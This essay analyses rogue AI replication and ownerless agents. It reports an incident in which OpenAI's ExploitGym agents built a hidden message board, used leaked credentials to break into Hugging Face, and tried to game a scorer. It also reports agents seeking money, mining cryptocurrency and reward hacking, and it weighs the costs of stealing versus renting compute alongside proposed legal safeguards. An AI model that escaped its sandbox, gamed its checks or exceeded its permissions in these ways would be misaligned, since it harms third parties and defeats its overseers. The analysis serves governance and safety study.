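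Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, study people who use AI to build worms that destroy data, rather than AI systems acting for themselves. They argue that finding the exploit is by far the hardest step. WannaCry and NotPetya, the major worms of 2017, both relied on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency and appeared within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about \$1 billion in damage and NotPetya about \$10 billion. Slightly different versions could have caused around \$100 billion. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry ended the attack after seven hours.

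Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records to estimate the added risk from AI. The survey asked what would happen if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, using an AI model with no safeguards that anyone could download. Under that scenario, the respondents' median probability of a worm causing at least \$10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Using their own damage model, Halstead and Righetti estimated the extra damage from the first major worm at about \$1 billion to \$10 billion a year. Each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

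The damage figures don't apply directly to rogue replication, because a worm that wipes disks destroys its own hosts, whereas a rogue AI needs them working and has reason to avoid notice. The part about exploits is still relevant. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, because Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They add that no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. If an open-weight model gets that good, anyone who runs it will be able to steal plenty of machines, at least until the owners fix the flaws.

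### Rent or steal?

Palisade puts the price of renting a chip that runs the 27-billion-parameter Qwen on an ordinary cloud at \$1 to \$2 an hour, or \$24 to \$48 a day. The larger Qwen costs \$120 to \$192 a day. Every rented copy has to bring in that much, so a rented population can grow only as fast as its profits or starting capital allow. A stolen server costs the agent nothing because the server's owner pays for the electricity, but the owner will eventually notice.

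| | Rented enclave with an AI chip | Stolen server with an AI chip | Stolen household devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least the ordinary cloud price, probably more | None after the break-in | None after the break-in |
| Speed of copying | As fast as the money comes in | Under an hour, plus the search for a target | Three to six days for a 26-billion-parameter model |
| Secrecy | Host can't read the memory, but sees a customer and a payment | Owner can read everything | Owner rarely looks, but the traffic shows |
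| Reliability | Good while the rent is paid | Good until the owner notices | Poor |
| Takedown | Few sellers, each with many copies | One owner at a time | No central switch |

Household devices would give an AI little computing power. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a network of two million of them would have the computing power of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting that many H100s would cost \$2,400 to \$3,840 a day at Palisade's price of \$2.50 to \$4 an hour for each chip. An AI with that much money would have little reason to hijack two million TV boxes for their computing power, but it might want them because there are so many and no single company can switch them all off.

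Such a network would also earn little. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* relays a suggestion that the network could support itself by selling its work on a freelance site. Fifteen boxes generating a combined 0.39 tokens a second would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. At an illustrative price of \$1 per million tokens, they would earn about three cents a day.

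If defenders take about ten days to find an intruder on a stolen server, each copy has to capture only slightly more than one new server in that time, on average, for the population to keep growing. This is easy while suitable targets are common but becomes impossible once they run out. Defenders would probably need less than ten days to find an AI that keeps an expensive chip busy around the clock. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that a replicator has to choose between speed and stealth, because copying a model sends several gigabytes to each new machine. A copy on a rented server can download its weights openly, like any other customer.

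A rogue AI could also steal an account on a commercial AI service instead of a machine. It would have immediate access to a frontier model, and the victim would pay for it. TechRadar lists this among the possibilities that Anthropic describes. It is the fastest and cheapest of them, but also the easiest to stop, because the company only has to close the account.

An AI that is good at hacking would probably steal most of its machines. Its ordinary copies are disposable, so an enclave would do little for them, and renting one would leave a payment for investigators to trace. But the AI would have reasons to rent a few. A stolen machine's owner can read any wallet key stored on it, so the AI's savings would be safer with the key in an enclave. And if small models remain too weak to spread by themselves, a large model has to direct them, and it needs a server. Anthropic's researchers ran GLM-5.2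 for this purpose on their own server. A rogue AI would need a similar server that doesn't belong to its enemies, and 16 H100 chips, enough for the slightly smaller DeepSeek-R1, would cost \$960 to \$1,536 a day at Palisade's prices. That server would be the network's weak point, because the small models couldn't spread any further if somebody switched it off.

An AI that has money but is bad at hacking would depend entirely on rented machines, as would an ownerless agent that obeys the law. Qu and colleagues expect such an agent to copy itself by paying for cloud services in cryptocurrency. The program EternalSeedBox has already used Bitcoin to buy servers for its own copies, without any of the skills that Palisade tested.

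Of the five requirements, paid hosting without customer vetting mainly eases compute. It removes the identity check that stopped every model in RepliBench, and it lets an AI rent a computer instead of breaking into one. It eases the model requirement for an AI that needs an open-weight model too large for the machines it has stolen. It helps with persistence as long as there are many independent sellers, since an AI that loses its stolen machines can start again on a rented one. But few sellers now offer enclaves with AI chips, and they would be easier to watch than thousands of hacked servers. Paid hosting doesn't help with adaptation, which depends on the model and its notes. It makes the money requirement harder to meet, because copies on rented machines need income to keep running, unlike copies on stolen ones.

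## Rogue agents in 2026: what they sought and what they did not

In the replication tests, models copied themselves mostly because a researcher had told them to. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers, which nobody had asked them to do. For several days they could use stolen passwords and hacked machines, and no one stopped them. If models of this generation tended to seek money, computers or a way to survive, these agents had a good opportunity to do so.

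### A message board nobody had planned

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and that it had denied the agents direct access to the internet. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

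OpenAI's tests include 898 exercises, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some appear to be impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control to reach the flag. The unsolved exercises made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that were stuck and had days left looked for another way to pass, and agents joined the discussion more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

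Agents began asking other agents for help during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in a software package store shared by OpenAI's agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI replaced the store in early July, after the agents overloaded it, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to leave messages in the replacement.

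METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' logs. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

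### Hacking a company to fool a check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

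This led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which they thought might hold records of earlier attempts or clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, gained administrator access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories.

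METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
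| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report emphasises the agents' search for solutions, whereas METR thinks they were mainly after the scorer. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test, and the list of what they sought includes neither money nor survival. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or passwords come closest to the resource-seeking that safety researchers worry about. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and collected access in case it proved useful.

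These figures are only a rough guide. METR's staff did the sorting with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and had no time to check it closely. The agents' reasons also come from their chains of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The agents' actions when their own existence was at stake are better evidence.

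### Agents that agreed to be sacrificed

Several of the board's projects needed an agent to try something that would probably crash it or make it fail its exercise. Agents that were running out of time often volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, which still had a very large budget for its own work, hesitated but eventually concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".

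It was less generous than it sounds, because the agent had already seen its flag by a route it thought would disqualify it, and so believed it had little left to lose. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, deleted its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk of failure was too high. These agents seem to have valued running only as a way to pass. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, some of those still active mistook the lockout for a technical fault. One decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the board that a password had stopped working.

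The group could outlast its members, because shutting down every agent from the first wave would not have removed what they had learned and stored. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer later directed projects involving hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

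This gave the group some persistence without copying model weights. It didn't have to start new copies, because OpenAI kept launching agents that could find the board. Agents' willingness to be sacrificed is also not reassuring in itself, because if they accept being shut down as long as the others continue, defenders gain little from shutting down one of them.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions, and a few had ethical reservations. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

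### How the agents were stopped

The attackers' largest setback may have been accidental. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process ended them but doesn't know which one. It almost certainly wasn't a deliberate response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face for another week.

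Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

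Another alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to the message board. The next day, it compared stolen passwords with Hugging Face and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. According to OpenAI, its staff then blocked ExploitGym, ended six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July, it found one more version and shut that down too.

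OpenAI owned the machines, models and logs and could cut them all off without asking anyone, yet it still took nine days to find the last version. Investigators dealing with an agent on rented machines would first have to identify the hosts and then persuade each one to act.

### Rogue but not sovereign

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called these agents rogue but "not truly sovereign". They were rogue because they had broken into another company without any human's knowledge or approval. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut the agents down. Ball points out that they did not copy their weights, try to obtain replacement computing power or take other steps that would make sense for an AI trying to survive a shutdown. He considers an agent sovereign if it pays for its own computers and has no single location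 where a human could switch it off.

The distinction is useful because people can easily mistake hacking skill for independence. The agents took over other people's computers, including machines at Hugging Face. They also broke into a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at a third company. They used these places to reach the internet, run commands and pass on data. But the model doing the reasoning remained at OpenAI throughout, so the extra computing power gave them no protection against OpenAI.

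The rogue agents had enough time to copy themselves. Twelve days passed between the first messages and OpenAI's response, whereas the models in Palisade's test took an hour at most to install a copy on a machine they had broken into. It is less clear whether the rogue agents could have obtained their own weights or found a stolen machine large enough to run them, because they never tried to copy themselves.

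The independent evidence on motive also covers only part of the incident, because METR's investigation looked at events up to 13 July. The agents gained their widest access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, by which time they controlled a cluster of machines and had credentials for several internal services. METR did not investigate what they wanted there, or whether they would have done something worse under different circumstances.

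### Looking for money to buy a phone number

An agent at Anthropic came closer to seeking money. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for its task. When that failed, it found a free email provider and stopped looking for money.

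Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on.

Even so, an AI can have a use for money in a task with no financial purpose. Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number because it had no way to pay. With a funded wallet and a seller that asked no questions, it could presumably have bought the number and continued. Services like Conway's can therefore benefit even an AI that doesn't want independence.

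ROME, a model from a team at Alibaba, reportedly went further and mined cryptocurrency during its training. Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for newly issued coins. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes a training system in which the model carries out tasks by running commands in many closed-off environments, and software then adjusts the model according to the results. A model trained this way has many chances to try commands that nobody foresaw, on machines the company pays for.

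Mining alone doesn't show that ROME was trying to get money. A mining program sends its proceeds to a wallet address, so it matters whose address that was. If the model had copied a command from a website, the coins may have gone to a stranger. If it had created the wallet itself, kept the key and later spent the coins on something it needed, that would look like the beginning of self-funding. An investigator would also have to rule out a person or ordinary malware using the same machines.

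Mining would also be a poor source of income for an agent that has to cover its own costs. Ethereum, once the most popular coin to mine on graphics chips, stopped using miners in 2022. An agent that rents AI chips to mine other coins would probably spend more on rent than it earned. Mining is attractive mainly when someone else pays for the hardware, as the AI company does during training.

### Seven hundred agents, but hardly seven hundred tests

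About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and by Ball's account none of them copied its weights. That seems like a lot of evidence that such behaviour is rare. Suppose each agent had the same small probability *p* of trying, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 700 would try is then

$$(1-p)^{700}$$

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.43 percent. So even under these generous assumptions, we can't rule out from the incident that one agent in 230 would try to copy itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and at that rate about 43 in every 10,000 would have tried.

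The evidence is weaker because the agents were not independent, which makes the incident closer to a single observation than to 700. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, worked on the same kind of exercise and read each other's messages. If one had proposed escaping with the weights, hundreds might have joined in, just as they joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The exercise also gave the agents little reason to seek an independent existence. OpenAI paid for their computers, and each agent's work ended when it submitted an answer, so it had no use for money left over afterwards. A model that has to run a business for a year would have more reason, because it fails if somebody switches it off before the year ends. The argument from instrumental convergence, which Ball also makes, is about agents with long-term objectives, so the July agents, whose objective was short-term, aren't evidence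 against it.

Training can also change what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had probed its surroundings more and more often over part of its training, because probing sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it choose the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. A developer who rewarded a model for staying solvent could accidentally teach it to hoard money or evade a shutdown in much the same way.

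Instructions can greatly change a model's behavior even without further training. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its model the software and standing instructions of its commercial coding product instead of the plainer ones it uses in research. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by more than 99 percent. OpenAI made this measurement itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But if changing the instructions and software can improve a model's behavior this much, someone else can write instructions that make it more dangerous.

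Ball writes that he has met people, a few of them wealthy, who told him they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe that mere computation can't be dangerous. An owner could make survival a goal in the first prompt, so the agents would not need to develop that goal on their own.

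## Who answers for an ownerless agent, and which safeguards are proposed

If someone releases an agent with instructions to steal, the authorities at least have a person to look for. It is harder to decide who is responsible when an honest developer's agent starts acting dishonestly years later.

Suppose a developer releases a translation agent like the one described earlier. An investor gives it \$50,000 in return for some of its tokens, and token holders share a fifth of its profit. The developer then destroys her access to the agent. For two years it does the work it is paid for. When orders become scarce, it begins taking advance payment for jobs it never does, and a shop owner loses \$5,000.

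Marino and Juels warn that victims of an ownerless agent may have no clear recourse. A shop owner harmed by one, for example, would have a wallet address and five possible defendants.

### Whom the shop owner could sue

The developer did not intend the fraud, so the shop owner would have to prove negligence. The claim has some chance because the developer gave a program money, customers and an instruction to stay in business, then discarded the only means of correcting it. Courts also tend to focus on the people behind software rather than the software itself. Qu and colleagues cite a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. But American product liability law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. And after two years of changing its own methods, the agent may behave so differently that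 nobody can trace the fraud to a decision the developer made.

People who invest in a company normally risk only the money they put in. Nobody incorporated this agent, so its investor and token holders can't count on that protection. In November 2024, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against several investors in Lido, a crypto service whose token holders vote on how it operates. He found it plausible that they had helped run it, which could make them partners and liable for its debts. He dismissed the claim against another investor because the complaint didn't show that it had helped run the service. On that reasoning, the investor who supplied the \$50,000 risks being held liable if he also influences what the agent does, while people who merely hold the token probably aren't liable. The shop owner could ask the holders to return what they received, but if 2,000 of them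 shared a fifth of her money equally, each got 50 cents.

The host has done nothing wrong as long as it only rents out a machine whose contents it can't read. Once the shop owner sends it evidence of the fraud, the host knows what it is running, and a court might hold it responsible if it keeps the agent online. More usefully, a court could order the host to switch the agent off. That would protect the next customer but wouldn't return the \$5,000. The shop owner would also first have to find out which host the agent uses.

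That leaves the agent, which has the money. Legal systems don't currently allow people to sue software, and a court can't move the agent's ether without its key. But if the agent still holds the shop owner's payment in stablecoins, a court could order the issuer to freeze it. She would therefore do best to seek a freeze before arguing about who is to blame.

### What the Tornado Cash cases settle

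The nearest precedent for an ownerless program is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools users' money so that outsiders can't tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. Its developers gave up the power to change the core contracts. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, authorities say criminals have laundered more than \$7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, a significant part of it linked to North Korean hackers.

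In 2013 guidance, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, classified people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who simply use it. An agent that spends its own earnings looks like a user. Allen and colleagues, who still treated this guidance as current in August 2026, explain that regulation has therefore concentrated on the points where people exchange crypto for ordinary money. An agent that receives crypto and pays its host in crypto never has to make that exchange.

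FinCEN's 2019 guidance classified mixing services as money transmitters. Under that guidance, a decentralized application that transmits money may also count as one, as may its owners or operators. FinCEN didn't explain how a program without an owner would register. These rules also do little to help the shop owner, because they cover people who move other people's money, and the agent in the example kept hers.

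The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024, in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that code nobody can change or control is not property. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025 and later acknowledged to Congress that mixers can have legitimate privacy uses.

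This ruling would protect an ownerless agent less than its builders might hope, because it concerned unchangeable code on a blockchain. An agent runs on somebody's machine and holds money, which is plainly property. The Treasury would still have difficulty applying the law to the agent's wallet, since the law covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, and a program is not a country or a national.

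American prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, to launder money and to evade sanctions. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and couldn't agree on the other two. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied. She did not rule at the hearing. Prosecutors had already asked to retry the two remaining charges between 5 and 12 October, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

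Prosecutors argue that Storm deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports his lawyers' answer that maintaining a lawful service for ordinary people doesn't make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. They cite a Supreme Court ruling about Cox, an internet provider, to argue that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. If they are right, a host that has only heard complaints about an agent is also safer from prosecution.

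A Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, has said that writing code without malicious intent isn't a crime, and that the department won't approve new prosecutions over truly decentralized protocols that only automate transfers between users. Crypto Valley Journal points out that this contradicts the department's prosecution of Storm. Galeotti's position is also only a policy, which a later administration could drop.

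The Dutch courts treated Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, more harshly. In May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering \$2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring so he could prepare his case. The judge who convicted him called Tornado Cash a tool for criminals "by its nature and design". That reasoning still applies after a developer walks away, since the design stays the same. But a translation agent isn't designed for crime, so the reasoning doesn't apply to the developer in the example either.

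A ruling less favorable to anonymous developers came in September 2026, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. However, Sterlingov was an operator in the ordinary sense. Allen and colleagues note that the case against Storm also depends on the work of running a service, and ask who the operator is when an agent does that work.

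This focus on continuing work creates a bad incentive, because the precedents favour a developer who makes her agent harder to control. If she keeps a key that can stop the agent, she looks like its operator, but if she destroys the key, she looks like someone who only wrote the code.

### Limits on the agent's money

Most of the proposed safeguards try to limit the damage without waiting for a court to find the guilty person:

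| Safeguard | Who must cooperate | Does it bind an agent built to avoid it? | Cost to privacy and lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending caps and circuit breakers | The developer, before release | No | Delays large legitimate payments |
| Vote to pause | The developer and enough voters | No | Voters can halt a lawful agent |
| Duties attached to assets | Courts, stablecoin issuers, exchanges | Partly; ether is out of reach | A freeze can hit the wrong person |
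| Limited legal personality | Lawmakers, and agents that register | No | Bonds and insurance exclude poor agents |
| Monitoring of automated server purchases | Compute sellers | Partly; stolen machines escape it | Sellers watch every customer's habits |
| Customer checks | Nearly all compute sellers | Partly; an agent can hire a front man | Nobody can rent anonymously |
| Agent identifiers and blacklists | Platforms, sellers, probably governments | Only where sellers check | People need identifiers too |

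Allen and colleagues argue that reputation can't protect an agent's customers, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They suggest that a smart contract could limit how much an agent spends and how often. A circuit breaker would suspend the agent's permissions if its spending suddenly sped up, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a panic.

Developers have their own reasons to want spending limits. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that was supposed to tip someone \$100 but sent tokens worth \$450,000. A cap of \$1,000 a day would have blocked the payment.

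A spending cap wouldn't have prevented the translation fraud, because the agent was taking money in, but it would have limited how much of the money it could spend. If the agent can spend at most \$100 a day and the shop owner complains after two weeks, at least \$3,600 of her \$5,000 should still be there. Somebody would need the power to return it. Escrow would have protected her better. On SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, a smart contract holds the buyer's payment and releases it only on delivery, although somebody still has to decide whether a terrible translation counts as delivery.

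A developer can avoid a cap simply by giving the agent an ordinary wallet. Marino and Juels also propose reversible transactions, kill switches for smart contracts, and wallets that require a human's signature. They want to limit these controls to AI agents so that other blockchain users will accept them. But they acknowledge that an agent's transactions are hard to distinguish from a person's. In practice, such rules would mostly cover agents that are disclosed as AI.

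A voting system would let a group, such as the committee that Suzuki wants, decide whether to pause an agent. Organisations that govern themselves by token votes already have much of the software for this. But their record is discouraging, and Allen and colleagues list bought votes, low turnout and the concentration of power among wealthy holders as problems.

An agent that owns its own token makes this worse, because it can vote. If it holds 10 percent of all tokens, as Spore.fun's agents did, and the owners of 12 percent of the rest vote, the agent casts 10 votes for every 10.8 that people cast. It can then block the pause unless more than 96 percent of the human votes support pausing. Some organisations count the square root of each holding to give small holders more say. An agent could exploit that by dividing its tokens equally among 100 wallets, which would multiply its votes by ten.

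The holders in the example also profit from the fraud, while the victims have no vote. A small security council that could overrule votes would act faster and be harder for the agent to defeat, but users would have to trust its members. Whoever decides, a pause affects only what the contract controls. It can withhold the agent's money or a key, but a copy on a stolen machine would keep running.

### Making the agent pay

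Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's and without human rights, so that victims would have a defendant with money. A court could then fine an agent or bar it from certain actions, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

The danger is that developers would blame the agent for harm that they expected and profited from. Qu and colleagues therefore want to attach duties to the agent's assets, so that authorities can freeze or seize them. They would also keep liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent's release, especially if it lacks required safeguards. This would change the outcome for the developer in the example. If the law required a stop control, she would be at fault for leaving it out, however long afterwards the fraud took place.

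A bond would have to be large to be of much use. A \$10,000 bond would repay two shops that had lost \$5,000 each, but forty such shops would recover only 5 cents on the dollar. Requiring a separate bond for every copy would also greatly slow replication. The blogging agent described earlier, with a surplus of \$4.57 a day, would need six years to save \$10,000 for each copy. Lawful agents with small businesses would have the same problem. Insurance would cost them less up front, and an insurer would probably refuse to cover an agent it couldn't stop.

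An agent built to avoid these duties won't register and will hold its funds in ether. The law can still be applied to the people around it, so their residual liability matters more than the agent's legal personality.

### Checking who rents the server

Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated server purchases and requiring some services to check that customers are human. But ordinary companies also routinely rent servers automatically. Suppose one rental in 100,000 comes from a rogue agent, and a detector catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a million rentals, it would catch nine or ten rogue rentals and raise about 10,000 false alarms. With so many false alarms, a seller could use the detector to decide which customers to ask for identification, but not which to cut off.

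In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes requiring anyone who rents computing power on a large scale to identify themselves from the start. This rule would cover a frontier model but miss many smaller ones. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's test ran on a single chip, which costs as little as \$24 a day to rent. An identity check that caught its copies would have to cover students and hobbyists who also rent single chips.

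An agent could also pay somebody to open the account. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents hire people to do tasks in the physical world. Even then, the identity check records who rented the machine, and a court can ask that person who is using it.

Ball's larger proposal is to give agents permanent identifiers. An agent that works for somebody would have to be traceable to that person, while an ownerless agent would have its own identifier. If an ownerless agent committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and authorities would freeze its assets, but law-abiding ownerless agents could keep trading. He would also bar ownerless agents, at least by default, from buying houses or operating machinery such as bulldozers.

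Human users would also need identifiers, which is a serious drawback. Ball wants people to remain free to speak anonymously, so the system should confirm that an account belongs to a human without revealing which one. He admits that nobody is close to building this, and doubts that Americans would trust their government to do it.

One version of the scheme would assign an identifier to a model or family of models, so that crimes by some copies could lead to a ban on all ownerless copies. Ball hopes this would encourage the AI systems that will build future models to make them behave well. Group identifiers would also let a criminal shut down competitors by misusing the model they depend on, then switch to another model. Identifying each agent separately is fairer, but an agent with a bad record can discard its identifier and apply for a new one. Suzuki's method of deriving an agent's weights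 from its key would tie the agent's actions firmly to one identity, but it doesn't stop someone from starting a new agent with a new key.

Ball opposes banning ownerless agents outright because he thinks a ban would push them into crime, as he believes the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because drug users can't buy the same thing legally, whereas a shop that wants a translation can buy it from an agent with an owner and would be little affected by a ban. His argument is stronger for agents that are already running and that nobody can recall, since a ban would leave them with no lawful income.

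### When only the honest obey

Criminals and anonymous enthusiasts will ignore these proposals, which is the strongest objection to them and one that Qu and colleagues also raise. But the agents these people run depend on hosts, model suppliers and coin issuers that are mostly ordinary businesses with offices and bank accounts.

Rules that bind those businesses leave the agent with fewer sellers, who can charge more. For an agent with thin margins, a small increase is enough. The blogging agent earned about \$28.57 a day, spent \$24 and needed \$46 for each new copy, while outsiders took down each copy at a rate of 0.08 a day. If *c* is the daily cost of running a copy, the population can replace its losses only if

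$$\frac{28.57 - c}{46} > 0.08$$

This requires *c* to stay below about \$24.89, so a price rise of less than 4 percent would eventually wipe out the population, even if the police did no more than before and all these agents ignored the law.

The reply has limits. A 4 percent increase would barely affect an agent that earns twice what it spends, and an agent that steals its computers pays no rent. Sellers in a country that doesn't enforce the rules would also attract customers whom other sellers turn away. Customer checks work best against agents that rent their computers and depend on a few sellers.

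### Whether builders need an agent without a stop control

The builders' case deserves serious consideration. The interviews described earlier showed that many of them want to protect customers from developers who steal. Enclaves can also support services that customers would otherwise have to take on trust. Allen and colleagues describe an exchange that promises not to look at customers' orders before making its own trades. If the exchange's program runs in an enclave, customers can check that it keeps the promise. Crypto developers also have a political motive, inherited from the movement behind end-to-end encryption and BitTorrent. They believe people should be able to communicate and trade without a powerful intermediary's permission.

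An agent that can be stopped can still offer protection from theft. The developer could keep a control that halts new business and returns customers' deposits, but can't read the agent's messages, change its instructions or send its money anywhere else. Remote attestation would let customers check these limits. If the developer wants to keep the rest of the code secret, a language model running in another enclave could inspect it and publish the result. Allen and colleagues discuss this method but caution that researchers don't yet know how well such audits detect code written to deceive the model.

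A dishonest developer could still abuse the control by halting a trading agent at a bad moment, or by threatening to. Sharing the control among several people would make this abuse harder. For example, seven people in different countries might each hold a key, and any four could pause the agent for two weeks. The pause would then end unless they renewed it.

The main conflict is over censorship, because a control that can stop a fraud can also stop an agent that publishes banned news or sends money to dissidents. Some governments would gladly use it that way. Dividing the keys to such a control among countries protects against misuse by one government but not by several acting together. Still, most tools for evading censorship don't need to be agents. BitTorrent has survived for decades without earning money, rewriting its own code or renting servers for its copies. Those abilities make an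 ownerless agent dangerous, and a dissident rarely needs all of them in one program.

There is a good case for requiring a stop control in any agent that can both earn money and copy itself, because the control is easy to include before release and may be impossible to add later. The duty should fall on whoever starts the agent, not on everyone who publishes code, because thousands of people could download a program like Automaton and its author can't supervise them all. Limiting the duty in this way would also avoid part of the free-speech dispute in Storm's case, where the defence says the government is criminalising the publication of software.

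One objection to a stop control is that hackers could attack it and officials could use it to control the agent. This risk is manageable if the control can only pause the agent. Another objection is that the developers most likely to cause trouble will leave the control out. That problem is real, but hosts and insurers could refuse agents that lack a stop control.

Lawmakers would also have to protect the people who hold the keys. Under the theory that prosecutors are using against Storm, someone who can halt an agent and knows that criminals use it might count as its operator, and few sensible people would take that risk. An exemption for people who can only pause an agent, and who act on credible reports of harm, would give the developer in the example a reason to keep her key.
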